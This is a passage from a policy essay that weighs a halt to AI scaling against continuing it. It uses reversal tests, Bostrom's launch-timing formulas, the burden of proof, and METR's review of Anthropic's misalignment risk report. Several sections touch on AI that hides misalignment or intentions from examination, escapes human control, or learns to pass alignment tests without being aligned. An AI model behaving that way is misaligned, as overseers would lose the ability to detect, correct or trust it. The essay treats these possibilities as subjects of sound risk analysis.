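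Supporters of a conditional halt can answer this test more easily. They can say that a higher level of AI capability would be better once developers know how to control it, so they do not need to believe that today's level is best. They need only show that the benefits of waiting outweigh the harms.

### Choosing the quantity to test

The reversal test challenges supporters of a halt when it is applied to the level of AI capability, which a halt would keep fixed and continued scaling would raise. When it is applied to the pace of progress, it instead challenges supporters of continued scaling, since scaling would maintain that pace and a halt would end it.

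| Position | If the quantity is pace | If the quantity is level |
|---|---|---|
| Continue at today's pace | Must explain why neither faster nor slower is better | Passes, because it favours a higher level |
| Freeze at today's level | Passes, because it favours a slower pace | Must explain why neither higher nor lower is better |
| Speed up | Passes | Passes |

Testing the pace of AI development treats the existing trend as the baseline, while testing its level treats the existing state as the baseline. A critic of a halt can make its supporters look biased by asking about the level, and a supporter can do the same to the critic by asking about the pace. A fair judge asks supporters about the level and critics about the pace.

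### A chip shortage that halves the pace

For the double reversal test, suppose an earthquake damages chip factories and cuts the pace of AI development from 100, today's level, to 50. A government could bring the pace back to 100 by paying for extra production elsewhere. If that production continues after the damaged factories reopen, the pace will rise to 150.

The judge asks whether the government should pay to restore the pace, and if so, whether it should end the extra production once the factories reopen. The cost should be small compared with what is at stake, because otherwise people may refuse just to save money.

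**Restore the pace, and keep the extra production.** Somebody who gives these answers should want the government to pay for the same extra production today, without an earthquake, and so raise the pace by half. A keen supporter of AI can accept this, but one who is uncomfortable with it has found a limit to the argument that faster progress saves lives, and should say where that limit is.

**The answers may be to restore the pace and to end the extra production later.** These answers are consistent, like those about height, but they imply that today's pace is best. The best explanation is that power companies, safety testers and regulators have planned for this pace and would cope badly with a much slower or faster one. Like other difficulties of transition, this supports adjusting slowly more than keeping the same pace for good.

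One answer is to leave the pace at 50. Supporters of a halt can give this answer and add that the shortage gives safety research more time. Someone who opposes any deliberate slowdown but gives this answer has to explain why a pace of 50 is acceptable after an earthquake but would be wrong to choose.

The best reply from opponents of a halt is that the two slowdowns have different consequences. A shortage caused by an earthquake needs no enforcement, so it creates no powerful regulator of the kind Robin Hanson fears. It also creates no overhang of unused chips, whereas a ban on training might. The double reversal test works only if both routes produce the same result, as they do in the story of the chemical. Supporters of a halt can answer by proposing a slowdown more like the shortage, such as a limit on chip production, though somebody would still have to enforce it.

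The test can also run the other way. Suppose a discovery doubles the pace from 100 to 200, and governments impose limits that halve it, back to 100. Later the discovery stops speeding things up, so keeping the limits would cut the pace to 50. Anyone who would impose the limits and then keep them has a reason to support halving the pace today. Supporters of continued scaling can avoid that conclusion by refusing to impose the limits, but then they are defending whatever pace developers can reach, and can no longer appeal to the present pace as normal.

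## Comparing halting and continuing under different baselines

The reversal test can expose a preference that nobody has justified, but it does not show which course would turn out better. That requires estimating and comparing the results of each course. Bostrom attempts this in his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, and his answer depends heavily on what he compares a launch with.

### The surgery comparison and the people it counts

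Some writers compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, in which a healthy player takes a pointless risk. Bostrom prefers to compare it to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. Without the operation, the patient might live for several months, with a small chance of dying each day. The operation is far riskier than one more day of waiting, but success would bring years of better health. When to operate depends partly on whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available.

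He asks only what would be best for people alive today, which philosophers call a person-affecting stance. An impersonal stance would also count everyone who might be born later, and he leaves that for future work.

### Deriving the limit on acceptable risk

Let *m* be the share of people who die each year and *q* the quality of a year of life, with 0 marking the world before superintelligence and 1 the world after a successful launch. If the same share *m* dies every year, the average person has 1/*m* years left, so yearly mortality of 1/40 means 40 years. Weighted by quality, the average person can expect:

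- *q*₀/*m*₀ without a launch
- (1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁ with an immediate launch, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once

Launching is better if the second figure is larger, which is true when

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀)

Bostrom gets his 40 years by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy of about 73. His 1,400 years is the life expectancy of people whose yearly risk of death stays permanently at about 0.07 per cent, that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. If life is no better after the launch than before, the formula gives the limits of his simplest model, 97 per cent for 1,400 years and 33 per cent for 60. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would rise only to about 99 per cent for 1,400 years but to about 67 per cent for 60, so quality matters much more when the extra life is short.

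### Changing only the alternative

These limits apply to a choice between launching today and never launching. Suppose people could instead wait ten years while researchers reduced the risk to 5 per cent. One person in 40 still dies each year until the launch, and success still brings 1,400 years of the same quality. The following is the author's own calculation, using the formula in Bostrom's appendix:

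1. The share of today's people who survive the wait is e^(−10/40), or 77.9 per cent.
2. During the wait, the average person lives 40 × (1 − 0.779) = 8.8 years.
3. The survivors then have a 95 per cent chance of 1,400 more years, which adds 0.779 × 0.95 × 1,400 = 1,036 years.
4. Waiting is therefore worth about 1,045 years.

Launching today is better only if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 1,045, so *x* must be below about 25 per cent. The table gives this limit for other cases.

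| Alternative to launching today | Limit if success brings 1,400 years | Limit if success brings 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Never launch | 97 per cent | 33 per cent |
| Launch in ten years at a 5 per cent risk | 25 per cent | 11 per cent |
| Launch in ten years at today's risk | 97 per cent | 33 per cent |

The prospects of a launch today are the same in every row. The limit falls in the second row because the alternative is worth 1,045 years instead of 40. Changing the baseline could not lower the limit, because it shifts the results of both options by the same amount. Someone who puts today's risk at 40 per cent should therefore launch if the only other choice is never to launch, but should wait if a ten-year delay would make the launch that much safer.

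Even if waiting ten years removed the risk completely, 22 per cent of people would die first, so waiting would be worth only about 1,099 years. Launching today would still be better at any risk below about 21 per cent.

The estimate that 22 per cent of people would die during a ten-year wait is probably too high. It assumes a constant yearly death rate of 1/40, which gives the right average lifespan but puts too many of the deaths in the early years. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 620 million in ten years, or roughly 7.5 per cent of the world's population. With that figure, the limit would fall from 25 per cent to about 11 per cent.

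### Bostrom's results on delay

Bostrom also works out the best launch date when safety research reduces the risk by a fixed fraction each year. People should launch once the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

where *r* is −ln(1 − *g*) and *g* is the fraction by which the risk falls each year. Before that point, further delay saves more expected years of life through added safety than it loses through ordinary deaths, and after it the reverse is true. The formula gives these results with his 40 and 1,400 years.

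| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Best delay if the risk starts at 20 per cent | Best delay if it starts at 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 69 per cent | None | None |
| 5 per cent | 32 per cent | None | 8.8 years |
| 10 per cent | 19 per cent | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50 per cent | 3 per cent | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90 per cent | 1 per cent | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

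Long delays make sense only when the risk starts high and falls at a moderate speed. If it falls very fast, researchers soon remove most of it, and if it falls very slowly, waiting achieves little. But the risk at the best launch date can still be alarmingly high. A risk that starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year would take about 76 years to reach 1 per cent, by which time most people alive today would be dead. In the model, the best time to launch is therefore when the risk has fallen to 32 per cent.

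Most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it at once, and when Bostrom allows for that caution, the best date becomes later. Giving extra weight to the worst-off makes it earlier, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and often less time to wait. His refinements rarely produce very long delays.

In his more detailed model, safety research speeds up once developers have a system capable of superintelligence but have not yet deployed it widely, because they can test the system itself. He assumes weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, and then a slowdown. In the model, the best plan is often to develop such a system quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely. This result depends largely on the assumed burst of progress, which nobody can measure before such a system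 exists. If safety research were just as easy beforehand, there would be less reason to hurry towards the pause.

### How a pause could go badly

Bostrom does not derive a policy from these models, partly because nobody controls the launch date. He lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm:

- An early pause may seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later, when it would help more.
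- An exemption for national security may move the work from civilian laboratories to military ones.
- Companies may spend their effort on paperwork that does nothing about the real dangers.
- Countries may cheat on an agreement, or come into conflict by accusing one another of cheating.
- People may stay exposed for longer to dangers from existing AI that better systems could have reduced.

The danger of a pause also depends on who pauses. A leading company can use up its lead on extra safety work without a regulator, and its pause ends when a competitor catches up, but Bostrom puts current leads at only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, but it is more likely to outlive its purpose. A worldwide ban would stop work from moving abroad, but if it became permanent by default, development could not continue anywhere. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China might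 instead agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle.

The list contains no probabilities, and Bostrom accepts that even a failed campaign could do some good, for example by attracting money to safety research. The calculation can still include such dangers. If the ten-year wait has a 20 per cent chance of becoming permanent, its value falls from 1,045 years to about 844, and the highest acceptable risk of launching today rises from 25 to about 40 per cent.

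### What the model assumes and leaves out

Most of the value of a launch in this model comes from the treatments that superintelligence is assumed to discover. Suppose a safe launch had only a 10 per cent chance of giving people 1,400 years and otherwise left them with their present 40. The highest acceptable risk, compared with never launching, would fall from 97 to 77 per cent. If the chance were 1 per cent, it would fall to 25 per cent.

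People might also find such treatments without superintelligence. If they had an even chance of doing so, they would live 720 years on average if it were never launched, and the limit would be 49 per cent. Bostrom agrees that an effective treatment for ageing would justify a much longer wait, but thinks one would be slow to come. He treats this as a variation on the main models, but one reader thought it should be a main alternative. Another reader objected that his simplest choice includes only ordinary life, long life and death, and leaves out fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI.

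The person-affecting stance matters even more. If superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be born afterwards, and a person-affecting calculation leaves out that loss. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder in which the drawback of waiting is the chance that something else destroys humanity in the meantime. If that chance is 0.1 per cent a year and all that matters is whether humanity survives, waiting ten years and then launching at a 5 per cent risk gives it about a 94 per cent chance of survival (0.99 × 0.95). Launching today is then better only if the risk is below about 6 per cent, compared with 25 per cent when only living people count.

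Even if we give weight to future people, a permanent halt is not safe, because other dangers keep accumulating. If those dangers carried a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction each year, humanity would have only a 37 per cent chance of surviving another thousand years.

One of Bostrom's footnotes says that the risk in his formula can also stand for the share of humanity that dies when superintelligence arrives. A reader objected that, by this formula, killing 97 per cent of people to give the rest 1,400 years would be an improvement, since 3 per cent of 1,400 is 42 years per person, above the present average of 40. Almost everyone would find that plan horrifying. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future people should prefer it to a 97 per cent chance of extinction, because the survivors could have descendants.

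Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, and that raising it does not make the risk acceptable. He added that deliberately killing people may be worse than letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same, and that some people care about how unequal the final outcome is as well as how fair the chances were. These distinctions are reasonable, but they also mean that a gain in average lifespan does not by itself justify a launch.

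### Häggström's criticism

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström says the paper came as a shock because Bostrom's earlier work had put so much weight on future people. He objects that Bostrom measures people's wellbeing and pays too little attention to what they want. Häggström himself cares about future generations, for example, and he thinks most people would be appalled by the idea that a chance of living to 1,000 could justify even a 1 per cent risk of being killed by AI in 2030.

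Häggström also objects that the paper does not mention consent. In the surgery comparison, the patient decides, but a company that launched superintelligence would be operating on everyone, including people who had refused. He thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

His third complaint is about how people will use the paper. He accuses Bostrom of preparing a motte-and-bailey defence, in which a writer encourages readers to draw a bold conclusion but retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold conclusion here is that the world should hurry, and the modest one is that hurrying follows from an assumption Bostrom need not share.

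Bostrom answered similar objections from other readers. He said that the person-affecting stance may be part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth working out separately, though it is not the view he would endorse all things considered. He also argued that governments in practice come closer to serving their present citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. Concern for relatives may roughly cancel out, since people who want a later date for their children's sake may want an earlier one for their parents'. On consent, he said that an analysis of the options can inform the decision regardless of who should make it.

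The last reply is sound, but it does not answer Häggström's question of who should decide. On the charge of overselling, Bostrom states his assumption in the paper's abstract and again at the start of its conclusions, and says that his analysis supports no particular policy. But the sentence in which he calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" does not repeat the assumption, and a politician could easily quote it alone.

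### Whether each course can be undone

Some differences between halting and continuing do not depend on the baseline. One is whether people could reverse the decision if it turned out badly. Extinction is permanent, and so is losing control to a system that nobody can switch off. But a government that halts training this year can normally allow it again next year.

But the halt's effects may be harder to reverse than the law itself. Better medicine that arrives later cannot help people who died during the halt. Researchers may change careers, officials may want to keep their powers, and a temporary ban may become permanent, as some moratoria have. If the halt drives the work into secret military projects, lifting it may not bring the work back into the open.

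Continued scaling is also partly reversible, at least at first. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one that people have downloaded. The argument from reversibility is therefore strongest against the step after which nobody could regain control, though people may not recognise that step until they have taken it.

Permanent losses also differ in size. If a pause delays a cure by a year, the resulting deaths are irreversible, but the survivors can choose differently next time, whereas extinction leaves nobody to correct the mistake. This is a reason for extra caution about extinction even if the expected deaths are equal, though it does not justify accepting unlimited losses to make extinction slightly less likely.

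### What people learn by waiting

Waiting has additional value if people might learn something that would change their decision. Suppose safe superintelligence is worth 100, staying with present AI is worth 40, and a catastrophe is worth −1,000. The risk that a launch causes a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 20 per cent. A launch is worth 89 at the lower risk and −120 at the higher one, which averages −15.5, compared with 40 for never launching.

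Now suppose a halt that costs 10 would reveal the true risk. People would launch if it was 1 per cent and stay with present AI if it was 20 per cent, so the halt is worth

0.5 × 89 + 0.5 × 40 − 10 = 54.5

which is better than both launching today and never launching. If the halt taught them nothing, it would only waste 10. Its value also depends on whether they could end it after good news. If the chance that they could not was above about 59 per cent, never launching would be better than starting a temporary halt.

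Learning about the risk is worth much less in Bostrom's simplest model. Launching beats never launching at any risk below 97 per cent in that model, so finding out whether the risk is 2 per cent or 50 per cent would not change the choice. A later model adds safety tests whose chance of failure equals the remaining risk. Developers launch soon if the system passes repeatedly and keep working if it fails. Testing improves the expected result in this model, but Bostrom warns that its value in practice depends on whether decision-makers would act on the results.

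People also learn by continuing, which is why Bostrom expects so much from testing an advanced system. In *AMA*, a 2026 question session about uncertainty over the far future, the writer Anthony DiGiovanni guessed that people are getting slightly better at predicting long-term outcomes. His main reason was recent AI progress, which he thinks has put people in a better position to reason about what will govern the far future. A halt ten years ago would have prevented that learning.

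Studying more capable systems helps only if people learn what they need before an irreversible mistake, while someone can still stop. A halt gives more time to study existing systems and design tests, but it cannot reveal how a system that nobody has built would behave. People would learn more under a halt that stopped larger training runs but allowed tests on the strongest existing models than under one that also banned such research.

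### The evidence for each chain of events

Each predicted harm requires several steps, and people can examine the evidence for each step without choosing a baseline. Continued scaling would end in extinction only if developers built systems far more capable than people, the systems acted against human interests, nobody stopped them, and they killed everyone. A halt would cause deaths through lost medicine only if it delayed superintelligence, the superintelligence would have been safe, and its discoveries would have reached patients in time.

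Deaths from disease are well documented because officials count them. The evidence that superintelligence would prevent those deaths is much weaker, and a halt is to blame only for deaths that superintelligence would have prevented. Bostrom notes that new treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to spread around the world, though he expects superintelligence to speed up medicine enormously. The extinction chain describes how a catastrophe could happen, but nobody has a record of past cases from which to calculate its probability.

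A judge should hold both chains to the same standard. Someone applies two standards if they demand a demonstration that AI can escape human control but take it for granted that AI can cure ageing. The same is true if they accept a plausible story about AI seizing power but dismiss an equally plausible one about a government misusing the powers it gained to enforce a halt.

People can make a harm look unlikely by dividing its chain into more links, so counting links is not enough. Four links with a 70 per cent chance each give a total of 24 per cent. If somebody divides the same events into eight links and still assigns 70 per cent to each, the total falls to 6 per cent. A harm may also have several routes, and two independent routes with a 24 per cent chance each give a total of 42 per cent. Both sides should describe the main routes to each harm in similar detail before anyone compares the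 totals.

### Steel's consistency requirement

The philosopher Daniel Steel builds equal treatment into the precautionary principle, which gives him an answer to Sunstein's argument that the strong version forbids everything. On his account, anyone applying the principle has to specify a kind of harm, how much evidence is needed that an activity could cause it, and a precaution. The precaution must also be consistent, meaning that the same harm and standard of evidence do not rule it out too. If several precautions pass, he prefers the less costly ones.

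A rule against anything that could conceivably lead to catastrophe would forbid continued scaling. It would also forbid a halt, which might conceivably leave humanity without the cure for some future plague. The halt therefore fails Steel's requirement, and the symmetry objection succeeds against this rule.

A rule with a higher standard of evidence might forbid an act only if there is a detailed mechanism by which it could cause catastrophe, with some evidence for every link. If the causal chain from continued scaling to extinction meets that standard, the rule forbids continued scaling. It allows a one-year halt to the largest training runs unless critics can support an equally detailed route from that halt to catastrophe. Their best candidate is probably an overhang followed by a sudden leap in capability. An indefinite worldwide ban is harder to defend because it would need powerful enforcement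 and would leave more time for other disasters.

Under Steel's requirement, critics must therefore establish line 5 of the symmetry objection separately for each kind of halt. The requirement also applies to supporters of continued scaling when they recommend it as a precaution against pandemics. If a plausible route to mass death is enough to justify that precaution, and continued scaling could also plausibly lead to mass death, the recommendation is inconsistent.

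People can manipulate the requirement by adjusting the rule until their favourite precaution passes. For example, if "catastrophe" means only extinction, a permanent dictatorship created to enforce a ban no longer counts. A judge should therefore define the harm and the standard of evidence before checking which precautions pass. Every rule strict enough to forbid continued scaling might also forbid every useful halt. The principle would then give no guidance about AI, and the judge would have to weigh the harms on both sides, as Sunstein recommends.

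### DiGiovanni's case for cluelessness

Weighing the harms may also fail to give an answer. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, argues that people who care equally about all the consequences of their acts, everywhere and for all time, have no justified preference between any two acts. If he is right, that includes halting AI and continuing it. His argument has three premises:

1. To prefer one act for its overall consequences, a person needs grounds to expect that an ideal reasoner with the same evidence would find its expected value higher.
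2. If people understand the possible consequences too coarsely, they have no such grounds.
3. People do understand them too coarsely, whichever two acts they compare.

He bases the third premise on what he calls unawareness. No one has thought of some outcomes, and familiar labels such as "misaligned AI takes over" cover futures of very different value. People have also repeatedly found considerations that reversed their view of an act. His clearest example is a campaign to make people eat less beef, which looks worse for animals if people eat a larger number of small animals instead.

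DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, proposes a rule for such cases. A person should consider every reasonable way of assigning probabilities and call one act better only if it has the higher expected value under all of them. His example is AI control, research on keeping untrustworthy AI systems in check. Using made-up figures, he guesses that it could lower the chance of an AI takeover by 2 percentage points or raise it by 1, perhaps by making companies complacent. He says that no evidence would justify more precise figures. Under his rule, a halt worth 30 on one reasonable estimate and −10 on another cannot be called better or worse than continuing.

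A common reply is that unknown good and bad effects should cancel out, so people can act on what they know. DiGiovanni answers that finding a new effect should change what people expect of the effects they have not found, so they have no reason to assume an exact balance. This is a fair answer, but even without an exact balance, the unknown effects may be too small to outweigh strong known reasons. He also needs to claim that the unknown effects are large enough to do so and could reasonably favor either side.

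*The Train to Arbitraryland* points out that if people are clueless in some decisions but can trust their best guesses in others, it is unclear where the line falls. It describes a contrived choice in which one button is guaranteed to be catastrophic overall, so people can justify preferring the alternative. This example counts against the claim that people are clueless in every possible case, but it does not show that the choice between halting and continuing AI is clear enough for a best guess.

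*From Cluelessness to Clarity* objects that DiGiovanni's rule is too strict, since a single reasonable estimate favouring the weaker option prevents a verdict. It suggests comparing the worst case under each option instead. For AI, the worst case without a pause is that developers deploy a dangerous system before anyone notices the fault. The worst case with a pause is that reckless developers do the same while careful ones build up work and release it all at once afterwards. The article calls this a tie, then considers how far practical measures, such as staged releases without a pause or new safety rules during one, could reduce the harm on each side.

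If both halting and continuing AI could end in extinction, Tokson's rule of choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad treats them as equal, even if one is a hundred times more likely to end that way. Asking how far each side could reduce the harm is more useful, but people would need estimates of how well the measures work, which DiGiovanni says they lack.

DiGiovanni's conclusion is narrower than it first appears, because he accepts that rules such as honesty and virtues such as compassion can still guide people who are clueless about total consequences. A government concerned only with its citizens over the next 20 years would avoid much of the problem, because it would not have to predict the whole future. It would still face part of the problem. DiGiovanni thinks people can trust their judgement when they understand the mechanisms and have succeeded in similar cases, but nobody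 has experience of superintelligence.

Cluelessness gives no more support to continuing than to halting. Someone who argues that development should continue because nobody can foresee the effects of a halt is treating continued scaling as the default, and needs a reason for that. DiGiovanni mentions that cautious steps, such as saving resources until the situation is clearer, might be justified even if most other acts are not. Saving money keeps most choices open, but delaying AI is one of the two options in dispute, and its long-term effects are just as hard to foresee.

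## Assigning the burden of proof and recording the decision

When nobody can show which course is better, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a government will halt the training of larger models if the chance of catastrophe is above 10 per cent, and the best studies put that chance somewhere between 1 and 20 per cent. If campaigners have to show that it is above 10 per cent, they fail and training continues. If developers have to show that it is below 10 per cent, they also fail and training stops. The burden would hardly matter if better evidence put the whole range on one side of the threshold. A range of 30 to 40 per cent would lead to a halt, and a range of 0.1 to 1 per cent would allow training to continue.

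The amount of proof required matters as well as who must supply it. In an American civil trial, the claimant usually has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, while a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Screening would put the burden of proof on developers. But neither American nor EU law requires permission to train a frontier model, so in practice the burden falls on anyone who wants to stop the training.

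### Who should have to prove what

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposed a pause in 2023, would leave the burden of proof on those who want one, because governments do not pause most new technologies. She also argues that a moratorium is such a heavy-handed use of state power that its benefits should clearly and significantly outweigh its drawbacks.

The appeal to custom is weak. Few new technologies could plausibly kill everyone, and governments already make the builders of drugs, aircraft and reactors prove safety first. The objection to heavy-handedness is stronger, because people who want to coerce others normally owe them a justification. But it does not apply to a company that chooses to stop. Belrose also predicts that a pause would raise the danger, for instance by pushing research into countries with looser rules, and she has to support that prediction with evidence. If neither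 side could prove anything, her assignment of the burden of proof would be a reason not to impose a moratorium, but not evidence that one would be dangerous.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the campaign group Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls on governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and control it, and until the public strongly supports building it. More than 71,000 people have signed the statement. In its announcement, the institute complained that companies were pursuing a potentially dangerous technology without guardrails, oversight or broad public consent.

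Consensus is a demanding standard, because a sizeable minority of scientists could keep the prohibition in place even if the majority were right. The signatories do not say who would judge when a consensus exists. The demand for public support, like Häggström's demand for consent, concerns who may impose the risk. It is separate from the question of safety, since the public might back an unsafe system or reject a safe one, and no test result can satisfy it. The institute's own polling found 64 per cent agreement with the statement and 5 per cent support for the status quo, so developers would have to persuade a lot of people.

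The philosopher Toby Ord also thinks that people who impose enormous risks on strangers should have to meet ordinary standards of evidence. In a July 2026 interview he pointed out that even a 1 per cent chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths. He also warned against treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual. His example is a town near a volcano that some experts expect to erupt within a year and others expect to erupt in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and it should start on earthworks in case it comes late. It should not pick the later date just because some experts support it.

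Ord was talking about when advanced AI will arrive, which he thinks could be in three years or more than a hundred, but the same reasoning applies to how dangerous it will be. That reasoning doesn't justify a halt either. The volcano example most directly supports preparing for both possibilities, as Carlsmith does when he urges governments to build the means to stop before deciding whether to use them.

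### One review under three burdens

An October 2026 review by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, shows how much the assignment of the burden of proof can matter. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend. It based this on a chain of eight claims, including that its models probably lack strong hidden abilities and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to exist without Anthropic knowing. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thought it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe, so its argument depends heavily on the claim that no such misalignment exists.

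Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low in July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

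| Burden | Result on these findings |
|---|---|
| Critics must show that the risk is high | Training continues |
| Anthropic must show that the risk is probably low | Training continues, on a best guess |
| Anthropic must confidently rule out misalignment | Training stops |

Supporters of continued scaling and supporters of a halt can therefore both quote the review accurately. They disagree about what Anthropic should have had to prove.

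The doubt about detection deserves serious weight because it can change the decision. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance, before testing, that a model is dangerously misaligned, and the tests pass 95 per cent of safe models. If they also pass 10 per cent of dangerous ones, a pass lowers the chance of danger to about 1 per cent. If they pass 60 per cent of dangerous ones, a pass lowers it only to about 7 per cent. A government that would halt when the chance of danger is above 5 per cent should therefore continue after a pass in the first case but halt in the second.

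Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only that version would have been too optimistic.

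METR (2026) had also given a mixed verdict on an earlier report by Anthropic, on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found some of the supporting claims weak, and it relied partly on the fact that people had used the model for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence about a model already in use, but a developer who must prove safety before training begins has no such record.

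Outsiders may also be unable to check whether a developer has met its burden of proof. Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI is speeding up the company's research. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

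The more basic problem, according to Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests. A developer with a heavy burden of proof could therefore fail to meet it even if the model is safe, because nobody has invented the right test. Critics with a heavy burden would fail because the developer holds most of the evidence. A government can deal with that by making developers disclose their evidence to inspectors, without deciding that developers lose every doubtful case.

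### Deriving the threshold from the costs of error

The amount of proof required should depend on how bad each mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that continuing would end in catastrophe, *H* the harm from halting when continuing would have been safe, and *K* the harm from continuing when it leads to catastrophe.

1. A halt is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *H*.
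2. Continuing is a mistake with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *p* × *K*.
3. Halting is better if *p* × *K* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, which rearranges to

*p* > *H*/(*H* + *K*)

If a needless halt does 1 unit of harm and a catastrophe does 9, the threshold is 10 per cent. The same formula applies to the old legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

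The harm of each mistake is measured against the right choice in the same circumstances, so the threshold does not depend on which option is treated as the baseline. Requiring campaigners to prove that catastrophe is more likely than not sets the threshold at 50 per cent, which is right only if a needless halt is as bad as a catastrophe. If developers must instead prove that there is no risk at all, the threshold is zero, which is right only if a needless halt does no harm or a catastrophe is infinitely bad.

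We can estimate the threshold roughly in lives. About 62 million people die each year. If safe superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths at once, a one-year halt would delay it by a year, and a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, the threshold is 62 million divided by 8,062 million, or about 0.8 per cent. For a ten-year halt it is about 7 per cent. This calculation overstates the benefit of superintelligence, because no technology would save everybody immediately, and it ignores future generations. Correcting either would lower the threshold. The calculation also assumes that a halt would prevent the catastrophe, and correcting that would raise the threshold. If halting averted only half of the catastrophes that continuing would cause, *K* in the earlier example would fall from 9 to 4.5 and the threshold would rise from 10 to 18 per cent.

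*K* is often the hardest number to estimate, but a range may be enough. If *K* lies between 9 and 999 times *H*, the threshold lies between 10 and 0.1 per cent. A judge should then halt if they put the risk at 15 per cent and continue if they put it at 0.05 per cent, wherever *K* falls in that range. If they put the risk at 2 per cent, they should halt only if *K* is more than 49 times *H*. Deciding whether a catastrophe is more than 49 times as bad as a needless halt may be easier than putting a value on either.

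Treating *K* as infinite does not help. Any probability above zero would then require a halt, but if halting also had any chance of leading to an infinite loss, the formula would give no answer and the symmetry objection would return.

If the risk still falls inside the range of possible thresholds, the calculation does not settle the question, and the judge has to assign the burden on other grounds. Two good grounds are who holds the evidence and who could undo their mistake. A developer training a frontier model holds the evidence and puts the risk on everybody else, which favours placing the burden on the developer. An indefinite worldwide ban could be very hard to undo, which favours placing the burden on the ban's supporters. A short halt to one training run is much easier to reverse, so its supporters should need less proof.

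### Why defaults last

*H* also depends on whether a halt ends when it should. Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that governments would tend to extend a temporary pause, because nobody can prove that a new AI system is safe when it might hide its intentions even under close examination. If developers had to prove safety before release, he did not expect them to do so within six months and doubted that they could in decades. Meanwhile, the overhang would grow, which would strengthen the case for another extension. He estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay advanced AI by more than ten years.

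Suppose a needless halt causes a loss of 1 if it is temporary and 20 if it is permanent. If the halt has a 20 per cent chance of becoming permanent, its expected loss is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 4.8. If *K* stays at 9, the threshold rises from 10 to 35 per cent.

Barnett's main example, Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power, is less clear than it looks because the moratorium returned the country to an older plan. German law had provided for a phase-out since 2002, and the government had postponed it in 2010.

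His other examples support both sides. In 1974, biologists voluntarily stopped some experiments on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, and they resumed them the next year after agreeing on precautions. The United States paused funding in 2014 for research that could make certain viruses more dangerous, and lifted the pause in 2017 when officials had a procedure for reviewing each project. The bans on human cloning and on nuclear tests in the atmosphere have lasted. The test ban, however, required a treaty in 1963, because the voluntary moratorium of 1958 collapsed when the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. These cases are too few to estimate a rate, but the two research pauses ended once people had rules to replace them, and nobody has agreed on such rules for AI.

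Ord sees the persistence of a moratorium as partly an advantage. A long moratorium might come to seem normal and discourage speculative investment, which would make it easier to maintain. He prefers "moratorium" to "pause" because "pause" suggests that work will restart automatically, and he wants society to restart only if it finds a compelling case for doing so.

Scaling also becomes harder to stop the longer it continues. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviews Nathan Calvin's complaints about Anthropic. They include the company's deals for $500 billion worth of computing and its decision to drop its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the deals were ordinary business and that the company needed the policy change for flexibility.

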